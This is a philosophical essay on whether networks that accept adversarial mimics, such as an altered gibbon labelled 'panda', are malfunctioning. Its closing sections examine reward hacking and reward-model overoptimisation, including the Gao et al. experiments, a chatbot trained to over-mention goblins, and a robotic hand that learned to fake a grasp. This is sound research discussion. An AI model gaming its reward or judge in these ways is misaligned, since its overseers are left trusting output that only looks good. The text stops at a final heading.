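*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) explores a similar problem through an imaginary classroom discussion. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". The system had learned these translations from language some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea.

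A pupil called Tau objects that this wasn't a real error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Another pupil, Alpha, replies that this would be true only if the specification was to run a learning algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, and doubts that it was. A third, Omega, thinks the specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which Tau calls a marketing slogan.

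Alpha and Omega are more convincing about what the system was for. Nobody runs a learning algorithm on Ukrainian web pages for its own sake. If the team had found a procedure that translated better, they could have switched to it without changing their goal. Likewise, the makers of the panda network would accept different photographs or a different loss, but they would have no use for a perfect gibbon detector. Tau is right that "translate well" is too loose for anyone to prove that a program does it, but it is precise enough to rule out the translation "Mordor".

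A fourth pupil, Beta, suggests that the classification depends on how Google fixed the problem. If the team only removed some text from the training data, one could treat the data as an input and say that the program contained no mistake. If they changed the algorithm, it contained a mistake. Epsilon finds it strange that the repair should decide this. The repair helps show which part of the design was at fault, but "Mordor" was already a bad translation before the repair.

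### Where the word "panda" comes from

One could also argue that the network is for recognizing pandas by appealing to what its output means. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons, and the long series of calculations that produced 550. This doesn't help, because the same program, trained on other examples, could have predicted people's political affiliation. The bank also explains that the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'.

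Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of this causal history. They build on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, according to which "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because people gave him the name and later speakers passed it on. A speaker can therefore refer to him even if most of their beliefs about him are false. Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of this type are modelled too closely on humans, so they look for more general versions that could apply to machines.

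This approach helps with the mislabelled badgers in the earlier example. The labellers already used "panda" for pandas, so when one of them wrote it under a picture of a badger, the label was false, and the word did not start to mean "panda or badger". If the network's output inherits its meaning from the labellers' word, the output "panda" is false of both the badger and the altered gibbon, even though matching the badger's label lowered the loss.

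But an output can have a meaning even if the system doesn't have the job of making it true. An "Exit" sign hung on a bedroom wall as decoration still means "exit", though its job there is to look nice. So the history of the word "panda" can show that the network's output is false, but we need something else, such as the makers' purpose, to show that a false output is a failure at what the network is for.

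### When people want different things

Iwan Williams proposes a theory of function for AI systems in his talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference programme, 2026). Etiological functions are those that depend on causal history. On Williams's definition, a system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it to predict the next word.

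Because of the "or" in this definition, a system can have several functions at once. Suppose a toy dealer buys the panda network and uses it to search second-hand listings for panda toys. Accepting a photograph of a soft toy is then an error by the designers' purpose but a success by the dealer's. The two purposes don't contradict each other, since each sets its own standard. Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki similarly argue in *Artifactual Functions* that the term "function" covers at least two kinds of thing, one arising from intention and the other from use.

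Conflicts are harder to dismiss when several people depend on the same output. The owners of a website may want a filter that removes every doubtful picture, while its users want one that leaves their own pictures alone. Kenton and colleagues raise the same issue about "what a human wants", which could refer to an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity. They treat this as a question about values that engineering alone can't settle. The filter has both functions under Williams's definition, which doesn't rank them.

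The definition may also count purposes that it shouldn't. Someone who uploads an altered photo of a gibbon to get the label "panda" is using the network to accept a gibbon, and read literally, the definition makes this one of the network's functions. But nobody thinks a lock is for letting burglars in, even if a burglar has found a way to use it like that. One repair is to count only the purposes of people entitled to decide how the system is used, which would include the charity but not the attacker. However, the function would then depend on who has authority over the system as well as on what people intend.

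A new use can change a network's deployment function without changing its parameters. Suppose the charity discovers that its network has learned to respond to the bamboo behind the pandas. On Tuesday, the charity stops looking for pandas and starts using the network to map bamboo. If the network accepts an empty bamboo grove, that was a false alarm on Monday but is a correct detection on Tuesday. On the selected-effect view, the network's function is the same on both days, because one day of new use has added nothing to its history of selection.

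People may even want the pattern that makes mimics possible. A researcher who studies the panda texture might run the network to collect every image file that contains it. A clothing company might want photographs of cloth with a similar texture. If all the pictures below contain the pattern, these are the verdicts on accepting them:

| Picture | Charity looking for pandas | Researcher collecting the pattern | Company looking for cloth |
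|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a panda | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Altered gibbon | Error | Correct | Error |
| Photograph of textured cloth | Error | Correct | Correct |

The altered gibbon is a mimic for the charity but a perfectly good find for the researcher. It is also a mimic for the clothing company, because the company wants cloth and the picture contains only the pixel pattern that such cloth would produce. An intention can therefore separate wanting a texture in the world from wanting a pattern in a file, even when the training data doesn't.

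Intentions can be vague, though. The makers of the panda network may never have considered cartoon pandas, people in panda costumes or a real panda with only one ear visible. They probably never thought about altered gibbons either, but asking for pandas rules out gibbons, however their pixels are changed, just as asking a friend to buy milk rules out white paint even if the person asking never thought of paint.

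The request does leave open whether a cartoon counts as a panda. Sometimes the makers' reason for wanting pandas settles this. A charity that sends a ranger after every detection has no use for a cartoon on a poster, but a picture library might want one. If the makers' reason doesn't settle it, there may be no right answer until someone chooses. In Petricek's dialogue, Epsilon says that a specification has to evolve as unexpected cases arise, and compares this to how mathematicians revised their definition of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, when odd examples turned up. Epsilon also applies this to "Mordor", but that case seems closer to the gibbon than to the cartoon, because anyone who wanted an accurate translation would have rejected "Mordor" from the beginning.

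### Do the parts have functions that nobody thought of?

The designers' purpose applies to the network as a whole, but researchers also want to know what its parts are for. Suppose one part becomes active when a picture contains a particular texture. Training produced that part. No designer put it there to detect the texture, and the designers may not know it exists.

Williams reports an argument from Hurshman, published in 2024, that the parts of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions. It goes roughly like this:

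1. A part gets a function from its designers' intentions only if they have suitable beliefs about how it works.
2. The engineers who build opaque networks have no such beliefs about the parts.
3. So these parts get no functions from the engineers' intentions.

The second premise is broadly right about what a network learns. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise observes that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task because they didn't design the solution. But engineers choose some parts. They add a last layer to turn the network's features into one score for each label. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an intended function for that layer, but it does apply to the texture part and other parts shaped only by training.

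Williams rejects the first premise. His example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted.

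He generalises this into a second definition, on which a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. The designers need intentions about the whole system but no beliefs about the component. This seems right about the concrete. When scientists discovered what the minerals do, they learned how the concrete worked. It would be odd to say that their discovery gave the minerals a function they had lacked for 2,000 years.

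A defender of Hurshman's argument could answer that the minerals merely have a causal role. They help to explain why the concrete lasts, as Cummins's theory allows, and calling this a function derived from the Romans' intentions adds nothing. Williams thinks it does add something. He sets three requirements for a theory of function that is meant to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent:

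- **Normativity:** a component must be able to malfunction, and not just play a different causal role.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state must be able to represent something wrongly.
- **Explanatory relevance:** the functions must help to explain what researchers want to explain.

A Cummins function fails the first requirement, as described earlier. A deployment function meets it because people have a purpose for the whole. If one batch of concrete lacks the plate-like structures and cracks in the sea, it has failed to do what the Romans wanted, and the missing structures explain why. A deployment function can also meet the second requirement. If a component is supposed to carry information about pandas and doesn't, it misrepresents.

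It is less clear how a part that has never helped could malfunction. Williams says that a part malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution, but his definition gives functions only to parts that do contribute. We can look at other batches of concrete, or at healthy copies of the same network file, to see what a part normally contributes. But if a part does nothing useful in any copy, it seems to have no function at which it could fail, even if the engineers badly needed something in its place.

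Selected-effect functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams's case against history depends on the third. Researchers who look inside networks usually want to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build systems that serve people better. They therefore ask how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, even though training may have favoured it for a different task. If a hospital uses part of an old animal classifier to find fractures, its doctors need to know what that part contributes to reading X-rays, regardless of how it helped to classify animals.

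This is a good reason to care about present use, but history can serve the same goals. Suppose engineers want to predict how the panda network will classify new pictures. If they know that training strengthened any pattern that correlated with the label, they can expect the network to have learned the bamboo as well as the texture, and they can test for both. Knowing only what the charity wants wouldn't suggest either test.

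### A part that responds to the texture

We can compare these theories on the texture part, assuming the texture is a non-robust feature, so an attacker can easily add or remove it. Of the charity's 1,000 camera pictures, 100 show pandas. The network finds 95 of the pandas with the part working and 80 when researchers switch it off. Its false alarms stay the same.

By Hurshman's argument, the part has no function derived from intentions, because nobody had any beliefs about it, and so there is no intended standard by which to judge it. The charity can still call the altered gibbon an error, because the charity's purpose concerns the whole network.

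On Williams's definition, the part does have a function, because it helps the charity find 15 more pandas, but it is harder to say what that function is. The part helps both by detecting the texture and by carrying information about pandas. Suppose an attacker adds the texture to a picture of a gibbon. If the part is for detecting the texture, it has worked correctly, but if it is for carrying information about pandas, it has misrepresented the gibbon. This is the same problem as the frog and the pellet, except that here the system's overall purpose is clear.

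A smoke alarm has the same structure. When someone burns toast, the sensor correctly detects smoke, but the alarm falsely indicates a fire. The owner bought the alarm to learn about fires, but that doesn't make the smoke sensor a fire sensor. By this reasoning, the texture part is for detecting the texture, and the error comes later, when the network treats the texture as strong evidence of a panda. This description is probably more useful to an engineer because it shows what to change. But Williams's definition doesn't require it, because the texture matters to the charity only as a sign of pandas.

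The answer is simpler for the researcher who wants the pattern itself. For that use, the part contributes by detecting the pattern, whether or not a panda is present. So a change in what people want from the whole network can settle the function of a part they don't know about.

Where people use the network matters too. Suppose a website invites visitors to fool it, and receives 100 pictures of pandas and 100 altered gibbons:

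| Texture part | Pandas accepted | Gibbons rejected | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Off | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The part still helps with 15 of the pandas, but it also makes the network accept 50 more gibbons. If "contributes" means improving the overall result, the part has a deployment function in the forest and none on the website, even though the two copies are identical. If helping with some pictures is enough, it has the function in both places. Williams's definition does not specify which meaning applies. Under a selected-effect theory, the part would have the same function in both places if both copies exist because of the same training and earlier successes.

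An adversarial bug is an easier case. If a quirk of the network makes no difference on ordinary pictures but causes errors on altered ones, it doesn't help the network find pandas, so it has no deployment function. A theory based on training history implies the same conclusion.

All of this assumes we know what counts as a part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats it as an open problem whether there is a single correct way to divide a network. One researcher may count each artificial neuron as a part, while another may look for directions, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. The texture detector might be a single direction, but only a small share of the work of 50 neurons that also help to detect ears and leaves. The makers' wish to find pandas gives no reason to prefer either way of dividing the network.

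## Is a system that accepts an imitation malfunctioning?

The charity can call the label on the altered gibbon an error without knowing whether its network is broken. People use "malfunction" both for machines that have broken and for working machines that give wrong answers. An undamaged compass, for example, can point the wrong way near a magnet.

A compass is broken if its needle has rusted to its pivot. A working compass held beside a magnet isn't broken, but compasses have never helped anyone find north under those conditions. The magnet turns the needle away from north, so if the compass is supposed to show north, it misrepresents where north is. If it is only supposed to show the direction of the magnetic field around it, its reading is correct.

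There are therefore four possible verdicts on a network that accepts an altered gibbon:

- It is broken.
- It works, but the conditions are not Normal.
- It works and misrepresents the picture.
- It works and is right by its own standard.

More than one of these can apply at once. Conditions that are not Normal often lead to misrepresentation, as with the magnet, but not always. Near the magnetic pole, an undamaged compass needle may swing about without settling, so it guides nobody but doesn't indicate a false north.

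### Birds, wasps and hoverflies

Millikan's Normal conditions, the circumstances that explain past successes, don't have to be common. Animal mimicry shows why.

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal is protected by resembling a harmful or distasteful one, called its model. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting. According to *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, Mostler showed in 1935 that inexperienced, laboratory-reared birds readily attacked wasps and their mimics. After encountering a wasp, they also avoided fairly crude mimics.

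Avoiding a striped insect helps a bird when the insect is a wasp. When it is a hoverfly, that condition is missing and the bird loses a meal, even though its eyes and memory are working as they did when avoidance helped. The presence of hoverflies is not a Normal condition for this response, even if they have been common around birds for a long time, because it never explained why the response helped.

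These birds can learn to tell flies from wasps. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) used plastic insects whose shape, colour, pattern and size lay at chosen points between a real fly and a real wasp. Wild great tits near Cambridge searched for mealworms in lidded dishes. Dishes with a fly on the lid held a mealworm, and those with a wasp were empty. After three weeks, 88% of the first 15 dishes that the birds opened at each feeder had flies on them.

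The team then added the in-between insects, all with mealworms underneath. After about ten days, the birds were visiting the wasp dishes last, even after those with insects that were 75% wasp. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a bird that avoids crude mimics in the wild may be able to tell them from wasps but lack the motivation to do so.

Other predators were worse than birds at telling the imitations from wasps. Praying mantises treated an insect halfway between fly and wasp much like a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when the insect was 75% wasp. The comparison with birds is rough, because the team trained these animals with unpleasant experiences instead of empty dishes. A mantis that avoids a half-wasp isn't defective just because a great tit would do better, since it sees as well as mantises generally do.

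Relying on only some of the available features is also not a defect. In another of the team's experiments, colour had the clearest effect on how long young chicks hesitated before attacking, and shape and pattern mattered less. A fly with the right colours but the wrong shape could therefore gain some protection, much as the altered gibbon gets the label "panda" from its texture.

If we judge the panda network by the charity's successes, its Normal conditions include that the texture comes from a panda. In the altered gibbon image it doesn't, so the network is working outside its Normal conditions. The same would be true of an unaltered photograph of a football that happened to have the texture, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker was involved.

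Millikan rejects two easier definitions of normal conditions, which would also fail here. The first, "conditions in which the thing works properly", is circular and would let us blame a network's every mistake on the conditions. The second is the conditions in which a thing's design would do best, which would include a world without cats for a mouse and a world without gibbons for the panda network.

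### How common are the mimics?

Taylor and colleagues note that the best response to an ambiguous insect is more cautious when wasps are more common or more harmful. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses 9 from attacking a wasp. If it meets 80 hoverflies and 20 wasps and attacks them all, it gains 80 and loses 180. It does better to avoid them all, even though it misses 80 meals. If only 5 of the 100 insects are wasps, attacking them all gains 95 and loses 45, so the bird does better to attack.

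A response can be mistaken most of the time and still serve its purpose. The number of hoverflies affects whether avoidance is worthwhile for a bird and so, over time, which responses learning and natural selection favour. It doesn't affect whether the bird is defective or whether it has misjudged a particular insect.

The same applies to the website that invites visitors to fool the panda network. The network accepted 95 of 100 pandas and 60 of 100 altered gibbons. If visitors now send 900 altered gibbons for every 100 pandas, it will accept 95 pandas and 540 gibbons, and its "panda" label will be right only 15% of the time. The owners should stop trusting the label, although the network works as it did before.

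It is reasonable for a bird to avoid hoverflies if this helps it avoid stings. But ordinary training doesn't treat a missed panda as worse than a false one unless the makers weight the loss that way, so we can't defend the network's acceptance of the gibbon as sensible caution about missing pandas.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

We judged the mantis by comparing it with other mantises. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) uses the same kind of comparison for artefacts and distinguishes two ways they can malfunction.

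An individual artefact is dysfunctional if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the engine, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses isn't dysfunctional if other guns of that type miss as often. If every pen of a certain model writes badly, the model is poorly designed, but the individual pens are not dysfunctional.

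An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but also has a harmful side effect that is avoidable. Floridi and colleagues mention a camera that took good pictures but overheated. A whole type misfunctions if three conditions hold:

1. Using things of that type typically produces the side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. There could be comparable types with the same function but without the side effect.

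A model of gas cooker that scorched the floor met all three conditions for misfunctioning, because other cookers don't do this. Floridi and colleagues say that a petrol car's exhaust fumes don't make it misfunction as long as there is no comparable alternative. They expected this judgement to change as cleaner cars became widely available.

Accepting an altered gibbon may not be a side effect, because rejecting gibbons is part of a panda detector's job. But if the job is defined narrowly as finding pandas in ordinary photographs, the acceptance is an unwanted side effect, and whether it counts as misfunction depends on the alternatives. Adversarially trained networks resist many such altered pictures but tend to get more ordinary ones wrong, so it is debatable whether they are comparable alternatives, as it once was whether cleaner cars were comparable to other cars.

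### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues argue that software can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy outputs 7 instead of 12. No copy is less reliable than the others, so none is dysfunctional. Floridi and colleagues say we should judge each copy as an addition program that works correctly, and attribute the mistake to the programmer's design.

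They treat other apparent counterexamples similarly. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, the hardware is at fault. If a correct program fails because the compiler that translates it into machine instructions has a bug, the fault lies in the compiler's design. Software as a type can't dysfunction either, because a failure in all its copies is a design error.

They do allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. For example, a word processor might restart whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and then indents the text, while a comparable program doesn't. But they conclude that Millikan was wrong to hold that members of any functional category can be defective.

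Part of this fits the panda network. Every healthy copy accepts the same altered gibbon, so no copy is worse than the rest. But judging the multiplication program as a program for adding means judging it by what it happens to do. By that reasoning, we should judge the network as a detector of pandas and altered gibbons, and it would never be wrong. Floridi and colleagues avoid this result for the design because they still compare it with what the makers specified. They also mention that a camera model that never takes pictures could count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. A fragile network could similarly be dysfunctional compared with image classifiers in general, so the claim that software can't dysfunction depends on comparing each copy only with identical ones.

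De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply more directly in *Can't Software Malfunction?*. They find two presuppositions behind the claim that all software failures not due to hardware are design errors. The first, "self-containedness", is that software is a self-contained unit. The second, "complete control", is that engineers use software to fully control what the machine does. If both held, software engineers would have more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts.

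They reject both. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, so engineers lack complete control over it. Creating and running it also involves many people and intermediate processes, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. De Haas (2025) adds, in a summary also called *Can't software malfunction?*, that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

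Complete control is even less plausible for trained networks. The programmer who wrote a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign could have found the mistake by reading the code, but the makers of the panda network can read every parameter and repeat every calculation without learning that the network relies on the texture.

This weakens the case for calling every wrong label a design error, but less than it may seem. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013, so makers can expect their network to accept some altered pictures, even if they can't predict which. The makers' lack of control also doesn't make any copy of the network dysfunctional, because all the copies still accept the same altered picture as a gibbon.

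Whether a system is self-contained matters more when its copies behave differently. Suppose two phones have the same network file and working chips, but their camera apps compress photographs differently. One app might remove a faint alteration that the other leaves in, so the same gibbon could get different labels. It would be hard to say which piece of software had failed, if any had.

### The conditions a system was built for

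Designers usually have certain conditions of use in mind, and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker includes these in her definition of malfunction, which Toyoshima and Jansen quote in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*. On her view, an artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it for its intended function, under the conditions it was designed for, and it fails to perform that function. The function must also be physically possible.

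An attacker who submits an altered picture of a gibbon isn't trying to find pandas, and the makers of an app for sorting holiday photographs may not have designed it for such pictures. If they didn't, the app's wrong label isn't a malfunction by Baker's definition. The same label is a malfunction if the makers designed the network to screen pictures from strangers who might try to fool it and its operator is using it for that.

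Toyoshima and Jansen also discuss a car chained to a block of concrete. The car can't drive away, but no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete. Similarly, the holiday app doesn't have the function of handling altered pictures, but the screening network does.

Jansen distinguishes having a malfunction from actually malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked spark plug has a malfunction even while it is parked, because it wouldn't start if someone tried. Likewise, a screening network that would accept altered images of gibbons has a malfunction from the day its owners install it, even if no one ever attacks it.

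### Error without history

A theory based only on what a system does now seems unable to identify the system's errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) suggests a way such a theory could do so.

They use a task from psychology. A person sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. One simple way to solve it has three steps:

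1. Check whether the shapes match.
2. Check whether the faces match.
3. Answer "yes" if the results of steps 1 and 2 are the same, and "no" otherwise.

To find out whether a network works like this, researchers look for internal activity that corresponds to each step, and then change it. Suppose the shapes match and the faces don't, so the network answers "no". The researchers replace the activity for step 2 with activity from a run in which the faces did match. If the network is carrying out these steps, its answer should change to "yes". In general, the requirement is

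τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, i is a change to it, and H is the simple computation. The function ω turns a change to the network into the corresponding change to the computation, and τ translates the network's internal state into the results of the computation's steps. If the two sides are equal for every change under consideration, the simple computation is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but preserves cause and effect.

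Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task did use these three steps. But no set of its artificial neurons corresponded to a step, and the researchers found the match only in combinations of neurons. This is another reason to doubt that makers fully control what a network computes.

Suppose a network almost carries out this computation. It judges 99 of 100 pairs of faces correctly, but the remaining pair, a frown and a smile, puts it into the state that normally goes with matching faces, so its final answer is wrong. Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to hold that the network misrepresents those two faces as matching. This verdict doesn't depend on how the network came to be or what anyone wants from it, although they assume that its inputs and outputs already have meanings.

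One objection is that a different computation, which checks whether the faces either match or are that particular frown and smile, fits all 100 cases, so by that standard the network is always right. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements this second computation, but they think the simpler one may still explain more. It may better predict what the network will do with new pictures. Or the network may belong to a larger system that tends to correct the odd answer as an error.

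Geiger and colleagues discuss a result that makes the choice of description matter even more. If we allow any translation between a network's activity and the steps of a computation, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They want translations that fit how the system works, since only these are likely to predict its answers in new situations, but they don't settle which translations those are. Under a theory that doesn't appeal to the system's history, an answer can therefore be an error, but only relative to a description that we have some reason to prefer.

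"Accept pandas" and "accept anything with the texture" are both simple rules for the panda network. If we want to predict the network's labels, we should prefer the texture rule, because it implies that the network will accept the altered gibbon. By that rule, the gibbon's label is right. But if the charity regularly corrects such labels and retrains the network, we have a reason to prefer "accept pandas", and by that rule the label is an error.

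### The verdicts compared

The table covers a case in which the makers and users want a panda detector, the network has had ordinary training, and nobody corrects its labels. The hardware fault is a defective chip that makes one phone label everything "panda", which Floridi and colleagues would call an operational malfunction. The causal-role column uses the account based on causal abstraction, because Cummins's own theory sets no standard that a part could fail to meet.

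| Case | Training history | Intention | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input that uses a non-robust feature | Disputed: the label is right if training selected for responding to the pattern, but misrepresents under conditions that aren't Normal if the label is for pandas. | Works and misrepresents: people wanted pandas, and the picture shows a gibbon. | Works and is right by its own standard: the simplest rule that predicts the network's labels includes the pattern. |
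| Adversarial bug | Works and misrepresents: the picture contains neither a panda nor a pattern that training favoured. | Works and misrepresents: the purpose excludes gibbons, however the alteration works. | Works and misrepresents: the quirk departs from the simple rule that describes the network elsewhere. |
| Fooling image | Usually works and misrepresents: such images never helped to lower the loss, though the verdict is disputed if the image contains a pattern that did. | Works and misrepresents: the image shows no panda, even if the makers never planned for such images. | Depends on the image: the label is right if the simple rule predicts it, and an error if it doesn't. |
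| Hardware fault | Broken: this copy can't do what training kept its settings for. | Broken: this copy can't do what people want it to do. | Broken: this copy no longer carries out the computation that healthy copies do. |

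## What imitates success for a system trained by reward?

When the panda network accepts an altered image of a gibbon, it produces one wrong label. Other networks evaluate the work of a second system, and their makers use the evaluations as rewards to train that system. If the evaluating network accepts bad work, the rewards train the second system to produce more of it.

We can treat any judge that assigns reward as a classifier whose intended class is good work. The judge might be a network that scores answers, a language model that grades them, or a set of software tests. A mimic is an output the judge accepts even though it isn't good work.

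### The machine trained on smiles

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then adopt what the simple ones had learned as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so something people can easily tell from a smile wouldn't fool it.

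Yudkowsky's example in *Magical Categories* (2008) is a molecular smiling face. If a machine is trained on smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, two ways of sorting things can both fit every training example, yet only one puts the molecular face with the smiles. How the machine generalises determines which one it learns, but the correct one depends on what people want, and the examples don't contain that information.

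He also counts the concepts a machine could learn from labelled pictures. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. Each way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of those that remain, so even after a million examples, the concept the machine learns depends almost entirely on how it generalises. The examples therefore can't guarantee that it will generalise well, though the count doesn't show that it would generalise badly.

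Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story, which he says may not be true, about a network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a documented case from 2018 in which networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

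The essay ends with a different problem. Even if the machine learned exactly what people call a smile, it might one day be powerful enough to wire people's faces into permanent smiles. These would be real smiles, so they wouldn't be mimics of the class "smile". People would have made the mistake of choosing that class when they wanted happiness.

### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model's judge is often a reward model, the kind of network mentioned earlier that learns from people's rankings of answers. The usual ranking compares just two answers to the same prompt. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard loss:

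L(θ) = −E[log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer that people preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, R is the score and θ stands for the reward model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that people prefer y₁. If y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If y₁ scores 2 points less, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

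A reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. This means no particular score marks an answer as good. To say that the model accepts an answer, we have to compare the answer's score with something, such as the score of a well-written answer to the same prompt.

The loss also depends only on the answers in the comparisons, which are mostly text that a language model would plausibly write. If no pair contains a page of gibberish, giving gibberish a high score does not increase the reward model's loss during training, just as accepting a gibbon with a purple triangle did not increase the panda network's loss.

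### Why training searches for mimics

Developers next hold the reward model fixed and adjust the language model to maximise

E[R(x, y) − β KL]

The KL divergence measures how far the language model's probabilities for different answers have changed from their starting values. For example, if the model used to give one answer a tenth of the time and now always gives it, the divergence for that prompt is log 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for this change.

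The scoring network stays fixed while its input changes, as in the search for altered pictures, but here another network produces that input, guided by the scores. The penalty on divergence works like the bound ε, except that it discourages large changes instead of forbidding them.

Good answers score highly, so the search may find them, and at first it often does. It moves towards mimics whenever they are an easier way to a higher score, even though nobody involved is trying to fool the judge.

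Rogero describes a harmless example from OpenAI, which built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above otherwise comparable answers that didn't. The chatbot learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, which also mentioned goblins excessively.

### Scores that rise and then fall

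To measure this effect, one needs to know how good the answers really are, and human comparisons are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment went like this:

1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
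2. The team used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. The team calls this overoptimisation.

One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely follows

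R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is not the weight on the penalty.) The starting model's average score counts as zero. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. The gold score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the ones the model gave at the start.

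These values are only for illustration. The largest test used n = 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take nearly 200 billion answers per prompt. With real proxies, the peak can come at a much smaller d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a larger d and makes it higher.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a different curve, d(α − β log d). Training the proxy on more comparisons helped under both methods, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A penalty on divergence raised the proxy score the model could reach at a given divergence but not the gold score, so in effect it only stopped the optimisation earlier.

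### What makes the true score fall?

Gao and colleagues consider random errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. An answer that scores one point higher on the proxy then has a gold score 0.8 points higher on average, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Choosing by this proxy still improves answers on average, but less than choosing by the gold model would.

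So noise of this kind can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Designing a reward that avoids the problem is hard. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that leaving some considerations out of the true reward usually doesn't produce such a proxy.

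Later work has extended these measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimise given the number of human comparisons available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used experiments in which the true reward could be computed exactly. The gap between one type of judge's scores and the true reward widened from the first steps of training, so early progress isn't always safe either.

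The gold model also leaves out people's own mistakes. In an older experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. That behaviour looked like success to the people judging it, so a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would have accepted it too.

### Empty answers

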